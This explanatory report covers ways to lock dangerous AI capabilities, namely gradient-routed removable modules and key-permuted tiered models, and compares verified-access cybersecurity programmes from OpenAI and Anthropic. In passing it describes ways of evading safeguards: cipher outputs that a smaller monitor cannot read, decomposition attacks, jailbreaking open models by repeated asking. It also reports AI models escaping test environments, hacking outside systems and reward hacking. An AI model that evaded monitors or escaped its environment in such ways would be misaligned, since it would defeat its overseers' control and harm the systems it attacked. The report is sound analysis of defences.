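They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that sees all the data. About 100 times during its training they measure its loss on each subject, and they fit the curve

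*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps so far and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants chosen to match the measurements. (This *α* has nothing to do with the multipliers in gradient routing.) Solving for *s* gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a loss of *ℓ*:

*s*(*ℓ*) = (*A*/*ℓ*)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio is *s*(loss of the tested model) divided by *s*(final loss of the baseline). If the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and the tested model's loss on virology equals the baseline's loss at step 12,000, the compute ratio is 12,000/20,000 = 0.6. A perfect method would score at least 1 on every permitted subject and 0 on every withheld one.

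A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has lost 40 per cent of its virology, because training has diminishing returns and the last 40 per cent of it may lower the loss only slightly. If *α* were 0.1 and *s*₀ were 0, for example, the model's loss would be only about 5 per cent higher than the baseline's. The ratio also does not measure how useful the remaining knowledge would be to someone planning an attack.

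### How well GRAM keeps and removes subjects

Roland and colleagues began with 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. They made four topics removable, including alien encounters, and trained a model with 26 million weights. One story opens with a boy named Samuel who hears a strange whirring noise outside before dawn. The model continued it with a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, but when the module was off, Samuel looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

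The compute ratios below are averages over five profiles, one with no removable topic and four with a single one.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The unlearning method, MaxEnt, takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about texts on the withheld topic. GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. The ratio of 0.78 for filtering looks high for models that had never seen a story on the withheld topics. Presumably children's stories are so alike that a model can predict most of an alien story without knowing about aliens.

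In a further test, the number of removable topics increased from 4 to 20. General performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on permitted topics at about 0.9, but the ratio for withheld topics rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.74. The total amount of text on removable topics was fixed, so each module had less to learn from.

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered four restricted subjects, about 40 million each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is rare rather than dangerous, and the researchers used it to represent a specialised or private body of code. They included general papers in the core data so that familiarity with the form of a scientific paper would not be mistaken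 for knowledge of virology.

GRAM, filtering and the adapters performed about equally on general text, permitted subjects and withheld subjects. With its module on, GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98. When the researchers tried to restore a withheld subject with a small amount of fine-tuning, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering.

Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles in this comparison. GRAM needed only one, so it used a fifth of the computing. GRAM also saves memory, because its four modules, with 49.2 million weights each, make the 800-million-weight model only about a quarter larger, while five filtered models have five times as many weights as one.

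The adapters reduced training by the same factor of five, and they are a familiar technique. This experiment therefore supports locking single capabilities more than it supports GRAM in particular. But Roland and colleagues warn that their set-up favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity for a subject with much more than 40 million tokens of training data.

### When half the labels are missing

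GRAM's clearest advantage came when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. They used models with 400 million weights for this test and made the modules much smaller because the original sizes did not work well.

Filtering and the adapters treat an unlabelled document as general text, so an unlabelled virology paper is used to train the core. GRAM instead switches on the core and all four modules and trains them all on the document.

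With every restricted subject removed, filtering and the adapters both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, where a lower ratio means more thorough removal. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, but its general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

Absorption would explain the surprising result that a model trained on all of the data forgets more than one trained on half-filtered data. On this account, training on the labelled papers specialises the virology module in virology. The module then contributes most to predicting unlabelled virology papers, so most of what the model learns from them is stored there too. Roland and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it directly.

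The result is promising because real training data has few reliable labels, but the missing labels in this test were probably easier to handle than those in real data. The researchers list labelling errors that depend on a document's content as an open problem. A real classifier might miss a whole type of document, such as informal forum posts about viruses, and then the virology module would have no labelled examples of that type to start from. The test also covered only the profile with all four subjects removed, so it does not show how well a model trained on half-labelled data performs on the subjects it keeps.

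### Larger models

Removal would be of little use for frontier models if it worked only in small ones, so Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The amount of general text increased with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the restricted subjects always made up 1 per cent of that amount. All the comparisons used the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects.

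GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every model size. As the models grew, the compute ratios for the withheld subjects fell, while those for general text and virology changed little. The researchers suspect that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. They suspect a large baseline model also learns nuclear physics itself, which a model can't do without the nuclear physics papers.

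This trend is relative, because the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and larger baselines know much more. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the withheld subjects than the smaller ones. So a frontier model with its virology module removed could have a very low compute ratio and still know more virology than any model in these experiments.

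The evidence is also thinnest for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion weights, compared with three at each smaller size. At 5 billion, GRAM did suspiciously well on virology. The researchers attribute this to failing to reduce the amount of virology text after they changed how the training program combined batches. Even this model is about 80 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

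None of the models had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That training might strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. The experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they carry out tasks. Some dangerous capabilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

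When Anthropic announced the work in July 2026, it had not used GRAM in any production Claude model and was not sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues concede that building GRAM into a real training pipeline would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. The developer also has to choose the restricted subjects and label texts about them before the main training starts, so if a finished model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody expected, there is no module to switch off.

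### A lock for weights that anyone can download

GRAM suits a provider that runs its own model. A developer could also delete the modules and publish the rest of the model, but then even qualified users who download it would not have its virology capabilities. Publishing the modules as well would make those capabilities available to anyone who downloads the model.

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues, at the Montreal research institute Mila, McGill University and the software company ServiceNow, proposed a way to publish all of a model's weights while reserving some capabilities for authorised users. They call the result a Tiered Language Model. The published file is the public version, and a secret key turns it into the keyed version by rearranging about 5 per cent of the weights without changing their values.

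Each entry in the key is a swap between two layers. It exchanges either two attention heads, which are separate units within the attention parts, or two neurons. The key for a model with 180 million weights contains 2 attention head swaps and 878 neuron swaps.

Moving a model's weights around changes what it computes, even though its components stay the same. Suppose a toy network's first layer doubles a number and its second adds 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 and then 13. If the two operations swap places, 5 becomes 8 and then 16.

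A developer cannot simply do this to an existing model. When the researchers randomly rearranged 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. A tiered model has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements, in two stages of training.

In the first stage, both versions train on the same public text. Call the movable weights *S* and all the others *R*. If *ℓ*_pub and *ℓ*_key are the losses of the public and keyed versions, the two groups of weights learn from different signals:

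- *S* learns only from *ℓ*_key.
- *R* learns from ½*ℓ*_pub + ½*ℓ*_key.

The public version cannot adjust *S*, so it learns to rely on *R*. This prepares it for the second stage, when *S* changes.

In the second stage, the developer freezes *R* and trains *S* on the private data, using the keyed arrangement. The public version contains the same weights in different positions, so it could still be affected. The training therefore minimises

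*ℓ*_private + *β* × drift

where *ℓ*_private is the keyed version's loss on the private data. The drift term measures how far the public version's predictions on public text have moved from what they were after the first stage, and *β*, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, sets how heavily this counts. (The drift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.)

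### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

El Feghali and colleagues tested the separation with three harmless abilities, because their models were too small to have dangerous ones.

The researchers first trained a 650-million-parameter model on English, then taught its keyed version Spanish using 4 billion tokens. The keyed version's loss on Spanish fell steadily, and its English did not get worse. The public version did not improve at Spanish, and its English stayed the same.

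Next, they trained the keyed version of the same model to follow instructions. In a standard test, another language model compared each version's answers with rival answers and chose the ones it preferred. Within 500 training steps, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50 per cent to more than 85 per cent, while the public version's fell to about 15 per cent. This shows a clear difference between the versions, but not that such a small model follows instructions well.

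In the last test, which was about individual facts, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the keyed version of a 180-million-weight model on their biographies. They then gave each version three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The keyed version answered correctly for all 400 people, while the public version never gave a correct answer.

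These clean results may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Nobody can work out an invented person's salary from public text, so the public version had no other way to get the answer. But a public model trained on a lot of general biology may be able to work out some virology.

The method also works with several keys. In one experiment, a model learned German, Turkish and Spanish behind three keys, and the public version's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 throughout. The tiers are cumulative, so a user with access to the third also gets the first two. Three keys therefore give four levels of access, counting the public one, while three GRAM modules would give eight profiles. Cumulative tiers suit an organisation with ranked security clearances, but they fit less well with least privilege, because a virologist in a higher tier would also get the cybersecurity capability in the tier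 below.

### The cost of a second arrangement

In their main experiments, El Feghali and colleagues ran both versions at every step of the first stage, which roughly doubled the computing needed for training. To reduce this, they trained several 180-million-weight models in which the keyed version ran less often. Running it at every twentieth step added only about 5 per cent more computing, and the keyed version was nearly as good as with the full schedule. The public version was unaffected.

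The public version of the tiered model also learned more slowly, needing about 6 per cent more training steps than an ordinary model of 180 million weights to reach the same loss on public text. If this and the 5 per cent overhead both held, matching an ordinary model's public performance would take about 11 per cent more computing (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11). That is a modest increase for a second version of the model, but nobody has measured it near frontier scale.

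Keys are very small because they list only positions. The researchers compared them with an adapter that had 1 per cent as many weights as the model. The adapter learned Spanish about as well as the keyed version did.

| Model size | Adapter | Smallest possible key |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million weights | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB |
| 650 million weights | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB |
| 100 billion weights | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB |

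A MiB is roughly a million bytes, a KiB a thousand and a GiB a billion. The key sizes are theoretical minimums, and the files the researchers used were larger. The last row is calculated, because they trained no model above 650 million weights. A key for a very large model could be thousands of times smaller than an adapter and would fit in an email. That makes it easy to send to an authorised hospital, but someone there could forward it just as easily.

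### Who operates the switch

With GRAM, the provider runs the model on its own machines and turns on the virology module for users it has approved. These users never receive the module itself, and the provider can turn it off again the next day. Users have to send every question to the provider, which a hospital with confidential patient records may be unable to do.

With a Tiered Language Model, anyone who has the key can switch the locked capability on or off on their own machine without asking permission, so a hospital can keep its records in the building. The developer chooses who receives the key, but after that it cannot see what they use the model for or switch the capability off in their copy.

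The designs also differ in what an unauthorised person gets. If a developer deletes a GRAM module before publishing a model, the published file lacks the weights that held most of the virology knowledge. A published Tiered Language Model still contains all of its private weights, but in an order that does not work. El Feghali and colleagues consider this an advantage for science, because withholding part of a model prevents outside researchers from studying it. However, attackers also get the private weights, so the lock's security depends on how hard it is to find the right order or recover the capability by retraining.

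## The view that access should depend on who the user is

A provider that can switch on virology capabilities for some accounts still has to decide which accounts. Neither GRAM nor the Tiered Language Model includes a way to make that decision. Supporters of verified access think the decision matters more than the design of the access control, and the access programmes that AI companies now run mostly don't build the control into the model's weights.

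### What identity adds to a request

In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed a critical security flaw. An engineer who has installed the fix may ask for a working exploit to test it, and a criminal may use the same words to ask for one to attack websites without the fix. When OpenAI demonstrated this request with the default GPT-5.5, the service flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and invited the user to join a verification programme.

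An example with invented numbers shows how checking the person could help. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the exploit in the same words, and 10 of them are attackers. A filter based only on wording can serve all of them or none, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being an attacker. If a check on identity and employer passes 90 per cent of the honest people and 1 per cent of the attackers, it admits 891 honest people and turns away 99. It also admits an expected 0.1 attackers, so the risk per admitted user falls to roughly 1 in 8,900.

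The benefit depends heavily on only 1 per cent of attackers getting through the check. If 30 per cent get through by buying or stealing verified accounts, the risk is about 1 in 300, which is still about a third of the risk with no check.

Wybitul objects to relying on the explanations users give in their requests, because attackers can write them too. Anyone can type that they work for the company that owns the server. A business registration or a letter from an employer is harder to fake.

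Credentials also help when an attacker splits a harmful question into several that look harmless, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. A provider that judges each question separately cannot refuse these without also refusing ordinary biology questions. If the provider requires credentials for the whole subject, the attacker needs them to ask even the harmless-looking questions.

If the provider approves the wrong person, it can quickly close the account. It can therefore risk approving people it has some doubts about, though it can't take back anything they have already learned.

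### Classify the answer, then check the person

Under Wybitul's proposal, the provider defines risk categories and publishes the credentials each one requires, so that people can obtain them in advance. A classifier then decides whether the model's output falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required credentials.

The first version would divide content into only two categories. Standard content, such as general programming, would need no verification. High-risk content would include advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and any cybersecurity material beyond the level of the most basic textbooks. To access high-risk content, a user would need an email address at a recognised organisation and confirmation of their affiliation from one of its authorised representatives. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking.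 The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

If the classifier is confident that an answer is high-risk and the user lacks credentials, the system refuses and lists the credentials needed for access. If the classifier is unsure, the system gives the answer and the provider logs it for review. Verified users get answers as normal, with logging in the background. Because the system allows answers when the classifier is unsure, it is not default-off throughout, and the provider can review those answers only after users have received them.

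The classifier could be a separate program that reads the model's output, and many providers already use one. This program is usually smaller than the model it monitors so that it does not slow the service down. An attacker can exploit the difference, for example by getting the model to answer in a cipher that the monitor cannot read.

Wybitul's alternative uses gradient routing, the method behind GRAM, to put virology knowledge in a small module with a gate. The model learns to open the gate whenever it needs the module, which also triggers the credential check. The gate therefore serves as the detector, and because it is part of the model, it is as capable as the model. The idea is attractive, but Wybitul offers no experiments to support it. It would also fail wherever virology knowledge had leaked into the rest of the network, since the model could then answer without opening the gate.

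Wybitul accepts that any such system would raise privacy concerns, give people unequal access and annoy users whose harmless requests it misclassified. The annoyance might require providers across the industry to coordinate, presumably because customers would otherwise move to one with fewer checks.

### Choosing which defenders to favour

Wybitul's system gives access to everyone with the right credentials. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes also considering how much good each user would do. It calls this differential access: shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

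The framework has three approaches, which become stricter as a model's capabilities grow:

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk | Nearly everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk, and some higher-risk | Defenders who pass checks, under detailed controls |
| Deny by Default | Highest-risk | A select few |

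To choose between them, a developer first assesses what the model could do for attackers and for defenders, then decides what it wants to achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software. It also ranks potential users by maturity (their ability to use the tool securely) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). A large software supplier may score highly on both, while a small hospital may be critical but have hardly any security staff.

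The main difficulty with this framework is that some of the organisations that most need protection, such as the hospital, are the least able to look after a dangerous tool. One proposed solution is for a government or a developer to keep a highly capable model to itself and use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems. The hospital would receive a list of its weaknesses without using the model. Developers could also release tools with reduced capabilities, or let vetted users work in a supervised environment.

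*Asymmetry by Design* argues that restrictions may not keep attackers from getting similar capabilities, since they can use open models slightly behind the frontier, steal better ones or build their own. Defenders who are locked out in the meantime fall behind. On this view, refusing a defender access is a security risk, and developers should recruit defenders as well as screen them.

### OpenAI's programme

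The first large programmes concern cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems, rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That December, OpenAI was planning a programme to give security professionals graded permissions, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*.

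OpenAI launched the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security tasks and can help reverse-engineer software (work out what a program does without its source code). AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* contrasts OpenAI's pitch of broader access for verified defenders with Anthropic's decision to give its new model to a small group of major companies.

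The programme has been called Daybreak since May. On 10 August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but the model itself was still trained to refuse many requests, such as attacks on live systems for testing purposes. Red gave users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to refuse less and perform better at some specialised tasks. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, removing the filters raised the completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, while switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber raised it to 95.0 per cent.

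By late November the rules had become more complicated. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Red is for organisations. According to OpenAI, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or either of the GPT-6.2 models. A verified defender in Blue therefore gets the same safeguards on the newest general models as an anonymous customer. OpenAI says it is working to extend looser safeguards on Astra to Blue.

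OpenAI's criteria for admission include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is close to criticality in the differential-access framework. It means that an applicant with a genuine identity and a harmless purpose can still be a low priority.

OpenAI has also tightened account security, since a verified account is worth stealing. Individuals now need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. OpenAI announced this requirement for 1 September, then gave existing individual users until 1 October.

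On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Select Red customers got it first, and the rest were to follow in the following weeks. At the end of November, Red members still needed separate approval to use it.

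GPT-6 Cyber also addresses the risk that a model will attack a server its user has no permission to test, which can happen even when the provider has verified an honest user. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) connects the model's design with a summer in which OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. OpenAI said it had trained the new model to be more cautious about users' intentions and less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route the developer did not intend.

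### Anthropic's two programmes become one

Anthropic began by giving access to far fewer users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. This was close to Deny by Default, and Anthropic chose the members largely because many others rely on their code. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies.

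In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained why it was cautious about a wider release. This would require safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to avoid interfering with defensive work. Anthropic said it had not built such safeguards and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer.

Meanwhile, security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. As of July this was a free scheme that reduced interruptions on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which are available to ordinary customers. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes and created three tiers:

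| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

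Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants. Running a power station is not enough to qualify for this tier. Anthropic expects most power station operators to use Defense Access, because they need to defend the grid and few need to attack it.

The rules have kept changing since the merger. In October, Anthropic was not yet considering applications for products customers would operate themselves. By December, it was accepting such applications for Defense Access if customers could not direct the model or see its raw output. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and no longer permits long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model.

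### Looser filters or a different model

These programmes are all called "trusted access" or something similar, but they give approved users different things. Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models. Red loosens them on more general models and also offers separate cyber models. A customer who selects Red still has to choose a cyber model to use one.

Glasswing originally gave its members a model that the public could not use, while the old Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on models that the public could use. The merged programme does some of both. Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so moving up a tier changes only the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports trials in which the safeguards stopped Opus 5.5 every time when it was used without approval, and never when it was used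 under Red Team Access.

Loosening filters is quick and easy to reverse, and the provider needs to run only one model. But the dangerous capability is then present in the model that everybody uses. A separate model lets the provider keep some specialised training away from the public, but the provider then has to run another model. OpenAI's separation is only partial, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on a general model that was already good at cybersecurity. That general model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

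For many customers, the looser safeguards stay off even after approval. Anthropic turns access on automatically for its individual and Team plans, but on most of its products an administrator must assign it first. OpenAI requires an administrator to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, staff who sign in through ChatGPT must then switch it on themselves. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also applies the standard safeguards when a request from an approved project does not specify a tier. With earlier models, such a request got the loosest safeguards the project was entitled to.

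### One firm applies

Suppose a company with a dozen employees tests other companies' security by trying to break in, with their permission, and wants Red Team Access from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the company would have to do to get it, as of December 2026.

An administrator applies for the whole firm. She gives its legal name, address and registration number, shows her own government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also describes the firm's work and attests to its security. Among other things, the firm must run background checks, control the devices its staff use and restrict outgoing network connections.

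The firm must then show that it does this kind of work. A recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation is enough. Without such evidence, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

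While the firm waits, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies for that tier. If Anthropic turns the firm down for Red Team Access, the firm keeps any lower tier and can reapply after seven days.

After approval, the administrator creates a separate workspace and adds the testers. Every administrator of the firm's account also takes a seat. If a larger firm exceeded its 75 seats, all of its workspaces would lose access until it removed someone.

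The testers can now develop exploits and simulate attacks with fewer interruptions. Some actions remain off limits, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security reports that the system also still blocks Red Team members from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The safeguards on biology stay in place in every tier, even for firms that have proved they can be trusted with exploits.

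The firm still can't use any of this for its clients without a second approval. The first covers work on its own systems and independent research, such as hunting for bugs that companies pay outsiders to report. For client work, the firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished report. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise an approved firm could sell access to people Anthropic has never checked. But the first approval alone is of limited use to a company whose whole business is testing other people's systems.

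OpenAI would be stricter about clients, because its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes security services that a company sells to others. OpenAI directs firms with such plans to a separate partner programme. The initial checks are similar. The firm fills in a form, an outside company called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI does its own review before deciding on a tier.

After setting up access, the firm can test it with the React exploit that GPT-5.5 flagged by default. OpenAI warns that the model might still decline to build the exploit and instead offer a program that checks for the flaw. A refusal could mean that the administrator made a mistake in the settings or that the request is still outside the rules.

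### Watching users and removing them

Verification at sign-up becomes less informative over time because staff leave, accounts get stolen, and firms can change what they do. Anthropic therefore normally requires members to let it retain their data, so that automated systems can flag suspicious activity and people can review the flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support that human review, and for now Anthropic limits the programme there to customers exempt from data retention.

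The monitoring has a notable gap because organisations that Anthropic already allows to use its Claude Fable or Mythos models without data retention can also use the verification programme without retention for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI treats data retention as a separate agreement, but customers who want GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

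Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove members for serving customers without approval. A member who loses access goes back to the standard safeguards on publicly available models.

Authority over the system being tested is much harder for a provider to verify. A registration number and a certificate show that the firm is real and its staff are qualified, but not that the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires users to have explicit permission for any system they do not own. Both companies rely largely on what users tell them.

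## The view that default-off access does more harm than good

A verification programme still shuts people out until they apply, and some never get in. Critics think this does more damage than the misuse it prevents. Some want developers to publish their models' weights. Others would accept access controls but object to how few people are approved, or to who decides. These arguments count against different kinds of control, and some are much stronger than others.

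### More defenders than attackers

Default-off access blocks everyone who asks about security flaws, and most of them presumably want to fix the flaws. In the invented example above, 990 of the 1,000 people who wanted an exploit were honest. Blocking all 1,000 would be worthwhile only if the average attacker did at least 99 times as much harm as the average honest user did good.

Both groups may also find the same help elsewhere. Allowing for that, a lock is worthwhile if

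*a*(1 − *s*)*H* > *d*(1 − *t*)*B*

Here *a* is the number of attackers the lock turns away, *s* is the share of them who switch to an equally good model, and *H* is the harm each would have done. For honest users, *d* is the number turned away, *t* is the share who switch, and *B* is the good each would have done. If nine in ten attackers switch and no honest users do, the threshold rises from 99 to 990. Verification lowers the threshold. For example, the check described earlier turned away 99 honest people and about 9.9 attackers, so the threshold with no switching was only 10.

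Nobody has good figures for *H* and *B*, so we can conclude little from the number of defenders alone. An engineered pandemic would do so much harm that even a ratio of 99 defenders to one attacker would hardly matter. The argument against default-off access is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

Critics have a good real example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. According to Tech Brew, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with frontier models from American companies, but their guardrails hindered the work. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs of the attackers' activity, Fortune (2026) reported. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites the case in arguing against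 a US ban on Chinese models, which would have left the company with only the models whose guardrails had hindered its defence.

An approved account with looser safeguards, which supporters of verified access can say Hugging Face needed, helps only a company that applied before the attack. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, according to Help Net Security, and an attacker may need less time. Even approval may not be enough. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the guardrails from open models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

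### Small and foreign organisations

Access programmes tend to favour organisations whose software many others use. OpenAI objected to this in April 2026, when Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quoted Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, as saying that OpenAI should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Baker wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only the "Fortune 50". OpenAI was opening its programme to every level of American government, down to local offices, but each office still had to pass vetting. OpenAI was therefore arguing for broader access within a vetting system, which is a much weaker position than opposing access controls altogether.

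Foreign users could also lose access because American companies must obey the American government. Louise Marie Hurel makes this argument in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. She wrote it after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which showed that allies could lose a frontier model overnight. Hurel expects other countries to respond by building their own models or relying on open ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so she thinks American restrictions may increase China's influence.

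The access controls probably aren't the only cause. One of Hurel's examples, Latam-GPT in Latin America, dates from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic has also admitted foreign members to Project Glasswing. The organisations that joined in June came from more than fifteen countries. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, names NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among them. Still, the programme's 200 or so members are a tiny fraction of the organisations with networks to defend.

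### Research that needs the weights

Some research can't be done through a chat window. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it relies on open weights for some of its safety research. It also points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open model. Once a provider changes or withdraws a hosted model, nobody can repeat an experiment on the old version. Stanford HAI, a university institute, also lists reproducibility among the advantages of open models that can outweigh a small loss of performance.

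The economic benefits are harder to estimate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run, but concedes that there are few studies of open-weight AI in particular. The centre, a European think tank, rejects unconditional openness and would let developers publish more capable models only as they show that doing so is safe.

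This argument is stronger against encrypting a whole model than against locking one capability. A developer could delete a GRAM module and publish the rest, and most researchers would still have something to study. Researchers who need to examine the dangerous capability, perhaps to find out how to remove it, would lose the most.

### A few people with the key

Even an access control that excluded only attackers would give power to whoever operates it. In a RUSI commentary, Hurel asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what excluded users can do about it. Each company makes its own rules and negotiates with the US government separately. Hurel argues that this makes companies easier to pressure, because one that has just fallen out with the government has little leverage to refuse a request. A shared standard would give that company a rule to cite when refusing.

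She accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access and for vetting experts. She proposes keeping the access controls but limiting them, with published criteria for trusted users and limits on the length and scope of early government access. She contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when officials may evaluate a model, with an American order that uses a classified threshold.

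Restricted access also makes a company's claims hard to check. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details of the flaws Mythos had found. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is true, the case for restricting Mythos is weak, but outsiders could not test the model to find out.

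Publishing a model's weights gives control only to people with enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $875,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues gave. A small organisation would have to rent the model from a hosting company, and the licence requires some of those companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

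### Attackers can use open models

The most damaging argument against default-off access, if it is right, is that attackers will download a different model instead. They seem willing to do so. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

AISI met little resistance when it tested such models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. A simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

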